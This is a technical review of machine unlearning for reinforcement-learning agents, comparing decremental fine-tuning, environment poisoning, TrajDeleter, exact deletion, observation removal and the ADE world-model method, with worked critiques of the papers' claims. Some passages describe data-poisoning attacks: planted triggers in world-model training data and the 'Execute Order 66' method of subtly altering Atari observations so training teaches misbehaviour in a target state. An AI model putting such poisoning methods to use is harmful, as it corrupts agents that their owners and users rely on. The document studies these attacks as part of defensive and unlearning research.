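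Another doubt is that the recommender may be unable to tell users apart. Its network receives each film's identifier, release year, genre and rating, and only the rating could differ between users. If the rating is the same for everyone, the network must produce the same output for a given film whoever the user is, just as the agent in the earlier example had to act the same way in T and W. Making recommendations worse for one user would then make them worse for anyone with similar tastes.

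The methods' main practical advantage is speed. Removing one of twenty grid worlds took 18.80 seconds with decremental fine-tuning and 20.17 seconds with poisoning, compared with 198.62 seconds for retraining on the other nineteen. Removing ten of a hundred took 64.83, 73.56 and 746.25 seconds respectively. Both methods were about ten times faster than retraining, which is consistent with their using about a tenth as much experience.

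In tests on grids from 5 by 5 to 15 by 15, the gap between the agent's reward before and after unlearning grew with grid size under both methods. This is weak evidence of deeper forgetting, because an agent that no longer knows its way can wander further in a larger grid and collect more penalties. Increasing the number of obstacles from 10 to 15 widened the gap under decremental fine-tuning, but a further increase to 20 added little. Under poisoning, the gap stayed about the same for all three obstacle counts. Both methods also still worked when the target environment's layout changed over five time steps, and when the researchers added small random disturbances to the agent's choice of actions.

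In the aircraft-landing task, collisions with obstacles tripled after removal under both methods. Ye and colleagues treat this as a warning about safety-critical uses. The increase follows from their definition of forgetting, because an agent that has to do badly at a task whose main difficulty is avoiding obstacles will hit more of them. The owner of a real aircraft or vehicle would have to keep it out of the forgotten environment, and that restriction would achieve much of what the unlearning was supposed to achieve. In *Safe-RULE*, Jiang, Zhu and Kong (2026) study unlearning for offline agents trained under safety constraints, motivated by the risk that someone has poisoned the agents' fixed data sets.

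### Why retraining left the score unchanged

Ye and colleagues compared their methods with two kinds of retraining. In the plain version, described earlier, an agent trained without the deleted grid world performed almost as well in it as the old agent. The same happened in Virtual Home and Maze Explorer.

Ye and colleagues count this as a failure, although it is the correct result if forgetting is defined by comparison with retraining. Another of their tests shows the conflict more clearly. They trained an agent on twenty environments, applied the removal, and then tested the agent in five environments it had never seen, where it still performed well. An agent that performs well in unfamiliar environments but fails in one particular environment has learned to fail in that one, so it still retains information about it.

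Ye and colleagues reply that good performance in the deleted environment could help an attacker work out its layout. That is a real concern if the agent memorised the layout. A retrained agent has no such memory, so an attacker watching it learns only from its general skill and what it perceives on the spot. Making the retrained agent fail might still frustrate the attacker, but that would protect the environment itself, since the agent holds no record of it.

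The definition works better in tasks where good performance depends more on knowing the particular environment. Suppose the only way to a destination is through a gap in a wall that the agent can't see from the start. An agent that knows the environment goes straight to the gap, while a newcomer has to search for it, so a longer route would be good evidence of forgetting. Film recommendation is probably closer to this case than the grid world is, because nobody can infer all of a person's tastes from other people's ratings. Before unlearning, an owner can check how much a task depends on such knowledge by testing the agent in new environments built the same way as the target. If the agent scores as well there, its high score in the target isn't evidence that it remembers the target, and lowering that score removes an ability it would have had without ever training on the target.

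The second kind of retraining is meant to make the agent score poorly in the target environment. Ye and colleagues call it non-transferable learning from scratch, after a technique that limits how far a model generalises. It needs stored experience from every environment, labelled by origin. The new agent trains on retained records with the usual squared-error loss, and on target records with the same loss multiplied by −1. Performance fell considerably in the target environment but held up in the retained ones. Removing one environment took 196.97 seconds, so the method saves no time over plain retraining.

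Reversing the sign of the squared error pushes a Q-value further from the estimate that a record supports, whether the Q-value is above or below it. The reversed loss therefore doesn't directly minimise the agent's reward, although Ye and colleagues describe it as doing so. In the earlier grid-world step, "right" had a Q-value of 4.0, "up" had 3.0, and the record supported 6.2 for "right". Ordinary training raised "right" to 5.1. Reversed training lowers it to 2.9, so the agent now prefers "up", as intended. But if the agent had overvalued "right" at 7.0, reversed training would raise it to 7.4 and strengthen the agent's preference for the move it was supposed to forget.

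The reversed loss has no minimum either. Starting from 4.0, the gap grows by half with every update, from 2.2 to 3.3 to 4.95 and onward. The low scores in the experiment therefore seem to come from scrambled Q-values, which ordinary training on the other records keeps from growing without limit. Reversing the sign of the rewards, which Ye and colleagues advise against, would at least train the agent towards a low return. An owner who needs a reliable benchmark for deliberate failure should train on reversed rewards in the target environment only and measure the damage in the other environments.

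### Do the methods have to work?

Ye and colleagues argue that environment poisoning does not risk catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites what a network learned earlier. They reason that catastrophic forgetting comes from a shift in the network's inputs, and that altering the transitions does not change the possible states, actions or rewards.

This confuses possible states with the states the agent visits. Ye and colleagues' own formula for how often a policy visits each state includes the transition function. In a two-state environment where the agent starts in A, moves right to B and stays there, the formula gives A a weight of 10% and B 90% when γ = 0.9. A wall between them keeps the agent in A and raises A's weight to 100%. The possible states, actions and rewards haven't changed, but the network now trains on A alone.

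The claim that rewards stay fixed is also doubtful, because Ye and colleagues list moving the destination as a possible alteration, which changes where the agent earns its reward. The mix of training data matters more than either point. The original agent learned from twenty worlds, but each round of poisoning trains it in only one. Records from the other nineteen are therefore missing from training, however closely the altered world resembles them. The good scores in the retained environments suggest that little overwriting happened in these tasks, perhaps because grid worlds require similar skills, but it could still happen where environments differ more. Mixing records from the retained environments into step 2 would be a simple precaution.

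The argument that decremental fine-tuning converges also has a gap. Ye and colleagues analyse the two terms of the loss separately. They show that the forgetting term can't exceed the sum of two quantities that they take to converge, but a term with such an upper bound can still fluctuate. For the retention term, they borrow a theorem about a learning procedure that approaches the optimal Q-values, and substitute the old agent for the optimal one. The theorem doesn't cover training the same network on a second, opposing objective.

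The forgetting and retention terms can conflict when target and retained states share weights. Suppose a network has a single weight w, which starts at 10 and is the highest Q-value in both a target state and a retained state. The forgetting term is then |w|, which is zero at w = 0, and the retention term is |w − 10|, which is zero at w = 10. Their sum is 10 for every w from 0 to 10, so the total loss is the same whether the agent has forgotten neither state or both.

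Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the two terms may not converge at the same time, and their plots show both levelling off at different rates in their runs. The owner of a new agent should still record the terms separately and compare them with actual performance, because a flat total loss is compatible with any of these outcomes.

Their analysis of environment poisoning proves even less about convergence. It bounds how far the scores of two policies can differ in a given environment, but the method changes the environment between rounds, and R_i rewards the owner's program for making the policy change again. Nguyen-Tang and Arora describe the work as an empirical study of approximate unlearning without theoretical guarantees, which seems fair, so support for both methods has to come from the experiments.

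### Choosing a method and spotting over-unlearning

Ye and colleagues recommend decremental fine-tuning for environments that are obsolete or private, and poisoning where the agent may have learned from attacks or misinformation. In a presentation of the work, they call poisoning more effective and say it needs more computing resources. The difference in resources is small, at about 7% for one grid world and 13% for ten. The evidence on effectiveness is mixed. In the film experiment, poisoning lowered accuracy for the removed user slightly more than decremental fine-tuning did, and it kept the other users' accuracy closer to the original. But the other users' average reward fell from 39.9 to 37.17 under poisoning, and only to 38.82 under decremental fine-tuning.

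The choice between the two methods will often depend on what the owner has access to. Decremental fine-tuning requires states from the target environment, a sample of retained states and a copy of the old agent. Poisoning requires an environment that the owner can alter repeatedly, which is easy in a simulator and impractical in somebody's home. *UBA-ORL* describes the work as applying only to online learning, but Ye and colleagues suggest that owners of agents trained offline could run decremental fine-tuning on stored records, or alter the states and rewards in those records to imitate poisoning.

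For most owners, decremental fine-tuning is the better first choice. It has fewer parts, and its retention term directly compares the new agent with the old one, so an auditor can see what the owner tried to preserve. Poisoning is worth trying if performance in the retained environments suffers. Ye, Zhu and colleagues have published source code for their work. Neither method can replace retraining when a request calls for an agent that behaves as if it had never trained on the data.

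Ye and colleagues see over-unlearning as the main weakness of decremental fine-tuning, and they give two causes. First, the environments have much in common, so lowering values in one can lower them in others. Second, the retention term takes effect only after the new agent has drifted from the old one. At the start the two agents are identical, so the term is zero and the first updates depend only on the forgetting term. Small updates and frequent saved copies let the owner go back to a point before the drift did too much damage.

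Average reward can hide damage in individual environments. In the grid world, decremental fine-tuning lowered the average retained reward by about 10 points, but worlds 18 and 19 each lost about 65, ending at −110.9. Sixteen of the nineteen retained worlds got worse and three improved. Poisoning left worlds 18 and 19 almost unchanged. In aircraft landing, the loss was spread more evenly. No single drop looks alarming, but all nineteen retained environments scored lower than before, which reveals the damage. An auditor should therefore ask for the score in every retained environment, with the largest loss and the number that declined.

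A higher reward in a retained world can also be a sign that unlearning changed behavior it should have preserved, though the agent's owner may welcome the improvement. World 17's reward rose from −110.5 to −65.6, but the agent's old and new trajectories there were only 70% similar, the lowest similarity of any retained world.

Environments that closely resemble the target are worth checking first. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Data Duplication* that unlearning one environment can degrade the agent in a near-copy of it. Before starting, the owner can rank the retained environments by their resemblance to the target and include the nearest ones in the retention sample. If the network can't tell one of them from the target, as with T and W, the owner has to decide whether fulfilling the request is worth losing the agent's performance in both.

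## Removing recorded trajectories or one contributor's data

A patient whose treatment records were used to train a hospital's agent can ask the hospital to remove the trajectories she contributed. Making the agent forget an environment wouldn't suit her request, because all of the hospital's records come from the same one. Gong and colleagues designed TrajDeleter for requests like hers to owners of offline agents.

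Deleting single steps would leave much of her record in place. Each step stores the state that follows it, and the next step stores that state again. If the hospital deletes only step 5, the state before it remains in step 4 and the state after it remains in step 6. Only the treatment and its reward are missing, and it may be possible to infer both from those two states. Training has also used the reward from step 5 to update the values of earlier states.

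Some models also carry information from one step into later ones. *ADE* (He and Zhang, 2026) studies models with a recurrent memory, which folds each new observation into a running summary of the episode. A deleted step remains in that summary until the episode ends or the memory resets, so *ADE* treats the step and everything after it as one unit. Even a whole trajectory isn't self-contained, because other patients' trajectories may include the same states.

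### How TrajDeleter works

The agents in these tests have a policy network that picks actions and a value network that estimates Q-values. TrajDeleter first trains the policy for 8,000 steps to increase this quantity:

average over retained states of Q′(s, π′(s)) − λ × average over deleted states of Q′(s, π′(s))

Here π′(s) is the action that the changed policy picks in state s, and Q′ is the expected return under that policy. The weight λ was 1 in the main tests.

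Suppose a state offers two actions worth 10 and 4, and the agent picks the better one 80% of the time. Its average is 8.8, so the better action is 1.2 above average and the worse one 4.8 below. Training makes the better action more common in a retained state, but rarer in a deleted state, where the signs of these differences are flipped. Decremental fine-tuning pushes the Q-values down directly, whereas TrajDeleter changes the actions and keeps fitting the value network to the recorded rewards. TrajDeleter's values should therefore fall only as far as the agent's choices get worse.

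Pulling a policy in opposite directions can make training unstable. TrajDeleter therefore ends with 2,000 steps of what Gong and colleagues call convergence training, which uses only retained data. It continues to improve the policy on retained states and brings the Q-values back towards the old agent's by reducing:

average over retained records of ‖Q′(s, a) − Q(s, a)‖

Gong and colleagues cite a theorem to show that this stage converges. The theorem assumes that the old agent is close to optimal, and it allows an error that disappears only if the value estimates are exact.

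The value network keeps learning from the deleted trajectories throughout the forgetting stage, so those data still influence the agent. This is because the policy update needs estimates of which actions are bad in the deleted states. The weighting is also uneven because both terms are averages over their own sets. When the owner deletes 1% of the data, each deleted state counts about 99 times as much as a retained one. In a state that is equally common in both sets, the two terms cancel, so they don't change the policy there.

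### TrajDeleter against retraining and simpler methods

Gong and colleagues tested six offline algorithms on three simulated robots, which are the one-legged Hopper, Half-Cheetah and the two-legged Walker2D. Each robot has to move forward as fast as possible. They selected 1% or 5% of the trajectories for unlearning and compared TrajDeleter with three alternatives. Retraining trains a new agent on the remaining data for a million steps. Fine-tuning trains the old agent on the remaining data for another 10,000 steps. The random-reward method also takes 10,000 steps, but keeps the selected trajectories and replaces their rewards with random numbers from the range seen in the data.

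The table shows the average percentage of deleted trajectories that TrajAuditor, Gong and colleagues' audit tool, still judged to be in the training data. Each pair gives the results for the 1% and 5% deletions.

| Method | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.6 and 3.7 | 0.0 and 1.1 | 1.5 and 2.3 | 199 to 223 |
| Fine-tuning | 74.4 and 73.2 | 52.8 and 45.6 | 62.4 and 57.8 | 3.2 to 3.7 |
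| Random rewards | 61.4 and 41.8 | 36.6 and 18.8 | 49.2 and 17.1 | 3.2 to 3.5 |
| TrajDeleter | 6.8 and 7.9 | 0.3 and 0.6 | 8.6 and 10.3 | 3.2 to 3.4 |

Gong and colleagues report that TrajDeleter unlearned an average of 94.8% of the targeted trajectories in about 1.5% of the time needed for retraining. Their figures for the three tasks (92.7%, 99.5% and 90.5%) average 94.2%, a negligible difference. Returns in new test runs differed from the retrained agents' by 2.2% or less on average. Fine-tuning probably unlearned so little because nothing in the remaining data contradicts what the agent learned from the deleted trajectories.

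Nearly all of TrajDeleter's shortfall comes from one algorithm, PLAS-P. With PLAS-P, the audit flagged 40.5% and 47.5% of the deleted trajectories on Hopper, and 51.6% and 60.7% on Walker2D, but it never flagged more than 1.3% with the other five algorithms. It is more likely that TrajDeleter failed to unlearn much of this data than that the audit is at fault, as Gong and colleagues suggest. They note that the audit recognised only 54% of the PLAS-P training trajectories in one Hopper test, but an audit that misses training data should flag too few trajectories, not too many. The audit also correctly flagged none of the deleted trajectories after retraining with PLAS-P on Hopper.

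In other cases TrajDeleter went too far. With the TD3PlusBC algorithm on Hopper, the audit flagged 7.2% and 9.8% of the deleted trajectories after retraining, but none after TrajDeleter. The retraining rates are the target because the retrained agents never saw those trajectories. The audit also relies on the agent's value estimates along the deleted trajectories, which TrajDeleter lowers.

The same policy collected the deleted and retained data, so the two sets must have been very similar. An agent that performs poorly only on the deleted trajectories has learned to distinguish them from the retained ones, like the agent that fails in one grid world out of twenty.

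Owners who adopt the method should focus on the length of the forgetting stage, because Gong and colleagues found that it mattered more than λ, which made little difference once forgetting had run long enough. Owners should also check whether convergence training helps on each task. Without it, returns on Hopper were about 1,300 points lower on average, but returns on Half-Cheetah were 284 points higher for the 1% deletion and 122 points higher for the 5% deletion. Skipping it barely changed the audit's results on the deleted trajectories in either task.

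### Exact deletion and what it costs

Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that deletion succeeds, so the owner doesn't have to rely on an audit. In their setting, the agent learns online, each user supplies one episode, and the policy changes after every episode. Subtracting a user's data from the final totals wouldn't be enough, because her episode also influenced the policy used with later users and therefore the data they supplied.

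The method depends on the learning algorithm being ρ-TV-stable, which means that replacing one user changes the distribution of everything the algorithm outputs by at most ρ in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

If a learner is stable, deleting one user's data rarely requires changing the policy. Suppose a learner produces policy A with probability 0.55 and policy B with probability 0.45, and without one user's data each would have had probability 0.50. The distance between these two distributions is 0.05. To delete the user's data, the owner keeps the policy if the learner produced B. If it produced A, the owner keeps it with probability 0.50/0.55, about 91%, and otherwise switches to B. Policy A then has probability 0.50, exactly as it would have without the user's data, and the owner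 has to change the policy only 5% of the time.

An ordinary learner stores exact counts of visits, transitions and rewards. One user's episode can change those counts with certainty, so the distance is 1 and the trick saves nothing. Nguyen-Tang and Arora store the counts in a binary tree and add separate random noise to each node. The leaves hold counts from single episodes, and the nodes above them hold sums over 2, 4, 8 episodes and so on. The total after seven episodes combines a node covering four episodes, a node covering two and a single leaf, so it contains three noise terms instead of seven. With a million episodes, each user affects only about 20 nodes.

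To delete a user, the owner replaces that user's episode with the dummy user's and works up the tree from the episode's leaf. At each node, the procedure randomly decides whether to keep the old noisy sum, much as it chose between A and B. If it keeps every sum, the policies don't change. At the first sum it rejects, it corrects that sum and the agent relearns the episodes after that node's block.

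Up to constant factors, the expected computation for a deletion is ρ√(ln T) times that of retraining, where T is the number of episodes. For a million episodes, √(ln T) is about 3.72, so the fraction is 0.37 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.037 at ρ = 0.01. A smaller ρ reduces the computation for deletion but requires more noise in the counts, which slows the agent's learning.

The measure of that loss is regret, the total reward the agent misses by not following the best policy from the start. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that the regret of their algorithm is at most, up to constants and logarithms:

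H²√(SAT) + H³S²A + H^2.5 × S²A/ρ

They also prove that no ρ-TV-stable algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of:

H√(SAT) + HSA/ρ

The next table applies these formulas to a small problem with 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per episode and a million episodes.

| | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion cost as a fraction of retraining, constants aside | 0.37 | 0.037 |
| Limit on the chance of retraining, constants included | 0.63 | 0.063 |
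| Regret added by stability in the upper bound | 1.6 million | 15.8 million |
| Regret added by stability in the lower bound | 5,000 | 50,000 |

The reward per step is at most 1, so the regret in this problem can't exceed 10 million. At ρ = 0.01, the upper bound is higher than that, so it guarantees nothing. A much better algorithm may be possible, because the part of the lower bound that depends on ρ is about 300 times smaller here than the same part of the upper bound.

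The algorithm gives an action the highest possible value until its noisy count passes a threshold, so the agent keeps trying it. At ρ = 0.1, with a permitted failure probability of 10%, the published formula sets that threshold at roughly 40,000 visits. A million episodes give each combination of step, state and action only 20,000 on average, so even this tiny problem would need far more users before the agent could learn properly.

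With more users, deletion takes less computation relative to retraining. Nguyen-Tang and Arora calculate that stability stops raising the order of the regret when ρ = √(HS³A/T). In the example, this value is 0.22, and deletion takes 83% as much computation as retraining. With a hundred million episodes, ρ falls to 0.022 and the proportion to about 10%.

Storage grows with the number of episodes. In the example with a million users, storing every number in the tree at standard precision would take about 200 gigabytes. The result also covers only tabular agents, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora leave neural networks as an open problem.

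Relearning is harder in practice. After a failure, later users have to interact with different policies, and the theory assumes that the owner can find out how each user would have responded to any sequence of actions. A simulator can provide these responses, but a shop's logs record only how customers responded to the products it showed them. The guarantee therefore holds for a real shop only if the shop can reconstruct the missing responses. It also doesn't cover people who request deletion in order to do damage.

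### Removing one kind of observation

An owner may need to remove a type of information, such as readings from a faulty sensor, instead of a person's records. *Selective Amnesia* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2026) removes one component of the agent's observations. Afterwards, the policy must ignore that component and choose the same actions as an agent trained without it.

Their method edits a table of Q-values by going back over the trajectories that the old policy produces:

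1. Wherever the component differs from its starting value, the method replaces the Q-value with the one for the same situation at the starting value.
2. It works back to the start of the trajectory, recomputing each Q-value from the reward and the Q-value that follows.
3. It recalculates the best actions along the same trajectories and takes the new policy from them.

Step 2 is necessary because earlier Q-values still include what the agent expected to gain from the removed information.

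Yang and colleagues measured how often the edited agent and a retrained one chose the same action. In one test, the agent walked along a chain of six positions to collect a key at the left end and open a door at the right. After the agent's position was removed from its observations, it matched the retrained agent completely. This was an easy case, because observing whether it has the key is enough to determine which way the agent should go. The two agents also matched completely on a 3 by 3 grid where the edited agent could no longer observe whether it had collected a token, both with and without the token's reward.

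The result was weaker on CliffWalking, a grid with heavy penalties along one edge. Yang and colleagues added an indicator that showed whether the agent had visited a waypoint, then removed it. Across ten policies, the edited agents agreed with retrained ones 85.76% of the time on average. About one choice in seven differed, and the agreement rate doesn't show whether those choices sent the agent over the cliff. The method is meant to cover deep Q-learning too, but all the reported experiments use tables.

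### Removing data from a learned world model

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts the result of each action, so an agent can plan or train without acting in the real environment. If the model learned from corrupted or outdated records, the errors may carry over into every plan made with it. He and Zhang correct such models by calculation, without further training or the retained data.

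The best fit of a linear layer depends on the data only through a few sums: the number of records, the totals of inputs and outputs, and the totals of their products. The owner has to save these sums after training, before any removal request arrives. When one does, the method, called ADE, runs the unwanted episodes through the model, computes the same sums for them and subtracts these from the saved sums. For example, if 1,000 numbers add up to 5,000 and 10 of them, adding up to 200, have to be removed, the mean of the rest is 4,800/990, or about 4.85, which can be calculated without looking at those 990 numbers again.

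ADE then edits the model's linear layers. It removes input patterns that are common in the unwanted data and almost absent elsewhere, and weakens patterns that the unwanted data left unusually strong in the recurrent memory. It also adjusts the layers that predict rewards and later states towards what the retained data alone would support. Between edits, it runs the unwanted episodes through the model again, so each edit reflects the corrections already made to the memory.

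He and Zhang tested four kinds of unwanted data on Half-Cheetah, Walker2D and Hopper. Two contained planted triggers, one that reversed the robot's velocity and one that added 100 to the reward. The other two came from environments with a tenth of the normal friction or double the body mass. The main tests used DreamerV1, an established world model, and compared ADE with seven other methods and with a model that had never seen the unwanted data.

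Before removal, the velocity trigger worked every time on Half-Cheetah and Hopper, and 91% of the time on Walker2D. ADE reduced these rates to zero on Half-Cheetah and Hopper and to 8.3% on Walker2D, close to the clean model's 7.8%. It also cut the false reward from at least 94 points to at most 0.25.

Plain fine-tuning removed the velocity trigger just as well, but it did more damage elsewhere. He and Zhang scored how well each model ranked possible plans, with 1 as perfect. The edited model scored 0.61 on Half-Cheetah and 0.84 on Hopper, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.37 and 0.43. ADE took about four seconds on average, less than a quarter of the time for fine-tuning, which also needed the retained data.

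The altered physics was harder to remove, because a heavier robot passes through much the same states as a normal one. He and Zhang scored each model by how much better it controlled the robot under normal physics than under altered physics. For the doubled mass on Half-Cheetah, ADE raised the score from 0.05 to 0.85, nearly matching the clean model's 0.86. On Hopper, the score reached only 0.33, compared with the clean model's 0.60. In a single run with a newer model, DreamerV3, ADE removed both triggers but recovered little of the normal physics after the mass change.

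ADE corrects the world model's predictions but does not remove every influence of the unwanted data. The encoder, which turns observations into the model's internal features, and the other nonlinear parts also learned from that data, and ADE leaves them unchanged. An agent trained inside the old world model also keeps what it learned there, so the owner would have to retrain its policy in the edited model.

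### Choosing a method

The choice depends on the request, the records still available and the guarantee that the requester needs.

| Request | Records needed | Method | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a contributor's trajectories from an offline agent | All the remaining trajectories | Retraining | A new agent trained without the data |
| The same, when retraining takes too long | Deleted and remaining trajectories, and both of the old agent's networks | TrajDeleter | Worse choices on the deleted trajectories, without a guarantee |
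| Remove one user from an online tabular agent | The full tree of noisy counts, and later users' responses to other policies | Exact unlearning | A proof that the result matches learning with a dummy user |
| Remove one type of observation | The Q-table and a way to reproduce its trajectories | Observation-level unlearning | Agreement with retraining in small problems |
| Remove bad or outdated episodes from a world model | The saved sums and the episodes to remove | ADE | Corrected predictions, with some of the old influence left |

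For an offline agent, retraining should be the default when the remaining data are available. It took less than four hours in Gong and colleagues' tests, and the result is much easier to defend. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the legal status of approximate unlearning is uncertain, so TrajDeleter is a risky answer to a privacy request. It makes more sense when the owner wants to change the agent's behaviour quickly and can retrain later. Even after retraining, some of the contributor's influence remains if her data helped to train the policy that collected the other trajectories.

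An owner who expects many deletion requests can divide the data before training and train a separate model on each part. Gong and colleagues mention this as an existing way to reduce the computation needed for retraining. If the data is split into ten equal parts and each contributor's trajectories are confined to one of them, deleting a contributor's data requires retraining on only a tenth of the data. Each model learns from less data, however, so the owner should check that the models perform well enough together before promising contributors quick deletion.

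## How learning spreads, keeps or reverses the change

Altered or deleted records affect an agent only through training, which can also spread the change beyond the target context or gradually undo it. Much of the evidence for both effects comes from ordinary forgetting, where an agent loses an ability that nobody meant to remove. Applying this evidence to deliberate removal is an inference, because an owner changes the agent more forcefully and in a chosen direction.

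### Back through the value estimates

Every Q-learning update includes the value of the next state, so a change in the target context also reaches the states that lead there. This is why altering rewards in T changed the agent's choice in U. Each update moves the change back one step, and the discount factor γ shrinks it at each step. With γ = 0.9, a fall of 10 in a target state's value lowers the value of a state five steps earlier by at most 5.9, and twenty steps earlier by at most 1.2. With γ = 0.99, the fall twenty steps earlier can be as large as 8.2.

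The actual drop is often smaller because the update uses the value of the best action in the next state. If the best action's value in a target state drops from 10 to 2 but another action is still worth 8, the state's value drops by only 2. Earlier states may also have actions that lead elsewhere, which can limit the drop further. An inflated value isn't limited this way along routes the agent already takes, and it can also spread to states where the agent used to choose a different route. A removal that makes the target look worse should therefore spread less than one that makes a bad action look good. This follows from the update rule, so it applies whether the change comes from unlearning, an attack or an accident.

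### Across shared parameters

In a neural network, a change can also reach states from which the agent never enters the target. The linear case shows how. If Q-values are weighted sums of features, one update for action a in state s changes the value of action b in another state x as follows:

change in Q(x, b) = α × gap × (features of s, a) · (features of x, b)

The gap is the bracketed term in the Q-learning update, usually called the temporal-difference (TD) error. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. With features (1, 1) and (1, 0), the product is 1, so a gap of −5 and α = 0.1 lower the other value by 0.5. With no features in common, the product is 0 and nothing spreads. When the spread makes the other estimate worse, researchers call it interference.

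*Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated interference with two unconnected rooms, each a 20 by 20 grid, whose best routes ran in opposite directions. A deep Q-network trained in the first room for a third of the run and then moved to the second, and its performance in the first room collapsed. A linear agent with separate features for each room kept its performance. The network's input included the room number, so labelling each environment in the observations is not enough to protect the retained ones.

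Training only the network's last layer may not limit the spread. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that updates to the last layer caused significantly more interference than updates to the internal layers, even at a lower learning rate.

An attacker can exploit shared parameters to change an agent's behaviour in one state by altering training data from other states. Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, made Atari agents misbehave in a target state that never came up in training. The attacker, who could read the agent's parameters, slightly altered some of its training observations so that the ordinary training update pointed in nearly the same direction as an update that would teach the misbehaviour.

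Results from the game Seaquest directly measure what a targeted change does elsewhere. In the target state, clean agents chose the action of moving up and right while firing 72% of the time. The attack altered a quarter of the observations, by at most 8 on a colour scale of 0 to 255.

| Action taught in the target state | Probability there after the attack | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
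| None (clean training) | – | 1,696 |
| Left | 92.5% | 948 |
| Down | 65.6% | 858 |
| Down and left | 85.3% | 842 |
| Up and right | 88.0% | 2,139 |

Three of the four attacks roughly halved the agent's reward in the rest of the game. The fourth used the same budget, but its agents scored higher than clean ones, so the corrupted images could account for some of the loss but probably not all of it. Foley and colleagues suggest that the fourth attack did not lower reward because the action it taught, moving up and right, is close to what clean agents already do. If so, the damage depends on how far the new action is from the old one, and an owner who can choose how the agent fails in the target state would do the least damage by choosing the failure closest to its existing behaviour. In Breakout, where clean agents had no strong preference in the target state, the attack did not reduce overall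 performance.

### Through the states the agent visits

When an online agent's policy changes, it visits different states and collects different data. A tabular agent keeps its old estimates for states it no longer visits, but an agent that uses a neural network may not, because interference from updates on other states continues to shift those estimates and no new data corrects them.

In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) pre-trained an agent on the video game Montezuma's Revenge from Room 7 onward, then trained it on the whole game from the first room. While the agent learned the early rooms, its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably. In another test, a simulated robot arm had to complete four tasks in a row and could already do the last two. It lost that ability while learning the first two,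 and in the end did no better than an arm trained from scratch.

A removal can create the same conditions. If the target is a corridor, an agent that has learned to fail in it will rarely reach the rooms behind it, even if the owner wants to keep what the agent learned there. During a round of environment poisoning, the agent trains only in the altered environment, so it visits none of the retained ones.

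Wołczyk and colleagues largely prevented the loss by storing the old agent's choices in states it already handled well and penalising the new agent for departing from them. With this method, the arm completed all four tasks 80% of the time. A similar penalty, applied to whatever states the new agent visited, failed in the same test because it also held the agent to its old behaviour where it had to change. This second penalty would probably work against a removal, since it would pull the agent back to its old behaviour in the target.

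### How long altered records stay in use

Suppose an agent adds one record per step to a full replay buffer, replacing the oldest, and trains on a random batch of 128 records every ten steps. In a buffer of 10,000, a record survives for 1,000 updates and is drawn about 12.8 times on average. In a buffer of 100,000, it survives ten times as long but is ten times less likely to appear in each batch, so the average is the same. Buffer size therefore changes how long the agent keeps using an altered record, but not how many times it uses it. With 500 altered records, the small buffer puts about six in every batch for 10,000 steps, while the large one puts at least one in about half its batches for 100,000 steps.

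The effect of altered records depends more on their share among records of the same state and action than on their share of the whole buffer. In the first grid-world example, "right" was truly worth 6.2, a false reward of −10 made it look worth −2.8, and "up" was worth 3.0. An agent that averages over its records will switch to "up" once more than about 36% of the records for "right" on that square are false, even if those false records are a tiny fraction of the buffer.

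Sanati, Lee and colleagues studied how buffer size affects forgetting in general in *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025). They trained deep Q-networks on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They measured forgetting by changes in the agent's predictions rather than its score. To do this, they made many copies of the agent, trained the copies for 40 more steps on experience simulated from the agent's own predictions, and calculated how far the copies' average predictions drifted from the original's. The idea is that an agent's own predictions contain no new information, so training on them shouldn't change what it predicts.

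Forgetting was high and unstable with small buffers, lowest at intermediate sizes, and moderate with very large ones. Sanati and colleagues explain that a small buffer holds only the latest experience, so its contents change quickly and the agent keeps overwriting predictions that the buffer no longer supports. With a very large buffer, the agent also trains on transitions from policies it has since abandoned, and these outdated targets make its predictions inconsistent again. Task performance was also best at intermediate sizes. They found a similar optimum for how often the agent trains and for how fast it updates its target network, the slowly changing copy that supplies the next state's value in each update.

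These results are limited because CartPole is a small task and the agents were learning it normally, with no removal or attack. In reinforcement learning, the measure could also count real learning as forgetting. A deep Q-network can't predict rewards or next states, so the copies have to interact with the environment, and they may learn something real during those 40 steps. Such miscounting might partly explain why forgetting rose and fell with the TD error during training, which Sanati and colleagues take as a sign that the agent uses forgetting to balance new and old knowledge.

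Altered records can crowd out retained experience in a small buffer. In a large buffer, old, accurate records of the target stay in use, so the agent keeps learning what it is supposed to forget unless the owner deletes them first.

The sampling rule can also speed up or slow down a change. In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023) let a world-model agent explore an empty arena for 500,000 steps and then added a ball. The agent took ten times longer to touch the ball than an agent that had the ball from the start. They attribute the delay to uniform sampling. If the buffer keeps everything, the first 10,000 steps after the change make up only 2% of it. When they instead favoured records that the agent had predicted badly or seldom trained on, its interaction with the ball improved more than sixfold. Altered records contradict what the agent expects,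 so a rule like this would probably pick them more often too, as it would clean records after the alterations stop.

### Whether the agent relearns

Clean experience corrects a false estimate only if the agent collects it. Suppose false penalties have pushed the estimated value of "right" down to −2.8 and the learning rate is 0.1. Ten clean records would raise it above the value of "up" again. But the agent now usually goes up. If it picks a random action 5% of the time, it goes right on only 1.25% of its visits to the square, so it needs about 800 visits to collect those ten records. The agent corrects an inflated value much faster, because it keeps choosing that action and receiving the true reward. An offline agent collects no new data, so it trains on the altered records in every pass.

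In the Montezuma's Revenge test, success in Room 7 began to recover only when the agent got back there, after about 20 million steps, and it didn't return to its original level. The robot arm's success on one of its old tasks had dropped to zero after 100,000 steps, although the network still gave a high probability to some of the right actions. By 500,000 steps, those probabilities had collapsed too. The arm later relearned the task with a different policy. An agent can therefore score zero early in a removal while keeping much of its old knowledge, and longer training may erase more of it. The forgetting in both cases was accidental, and a network that its owner has deliberately trained to fail might recover faster or slower.

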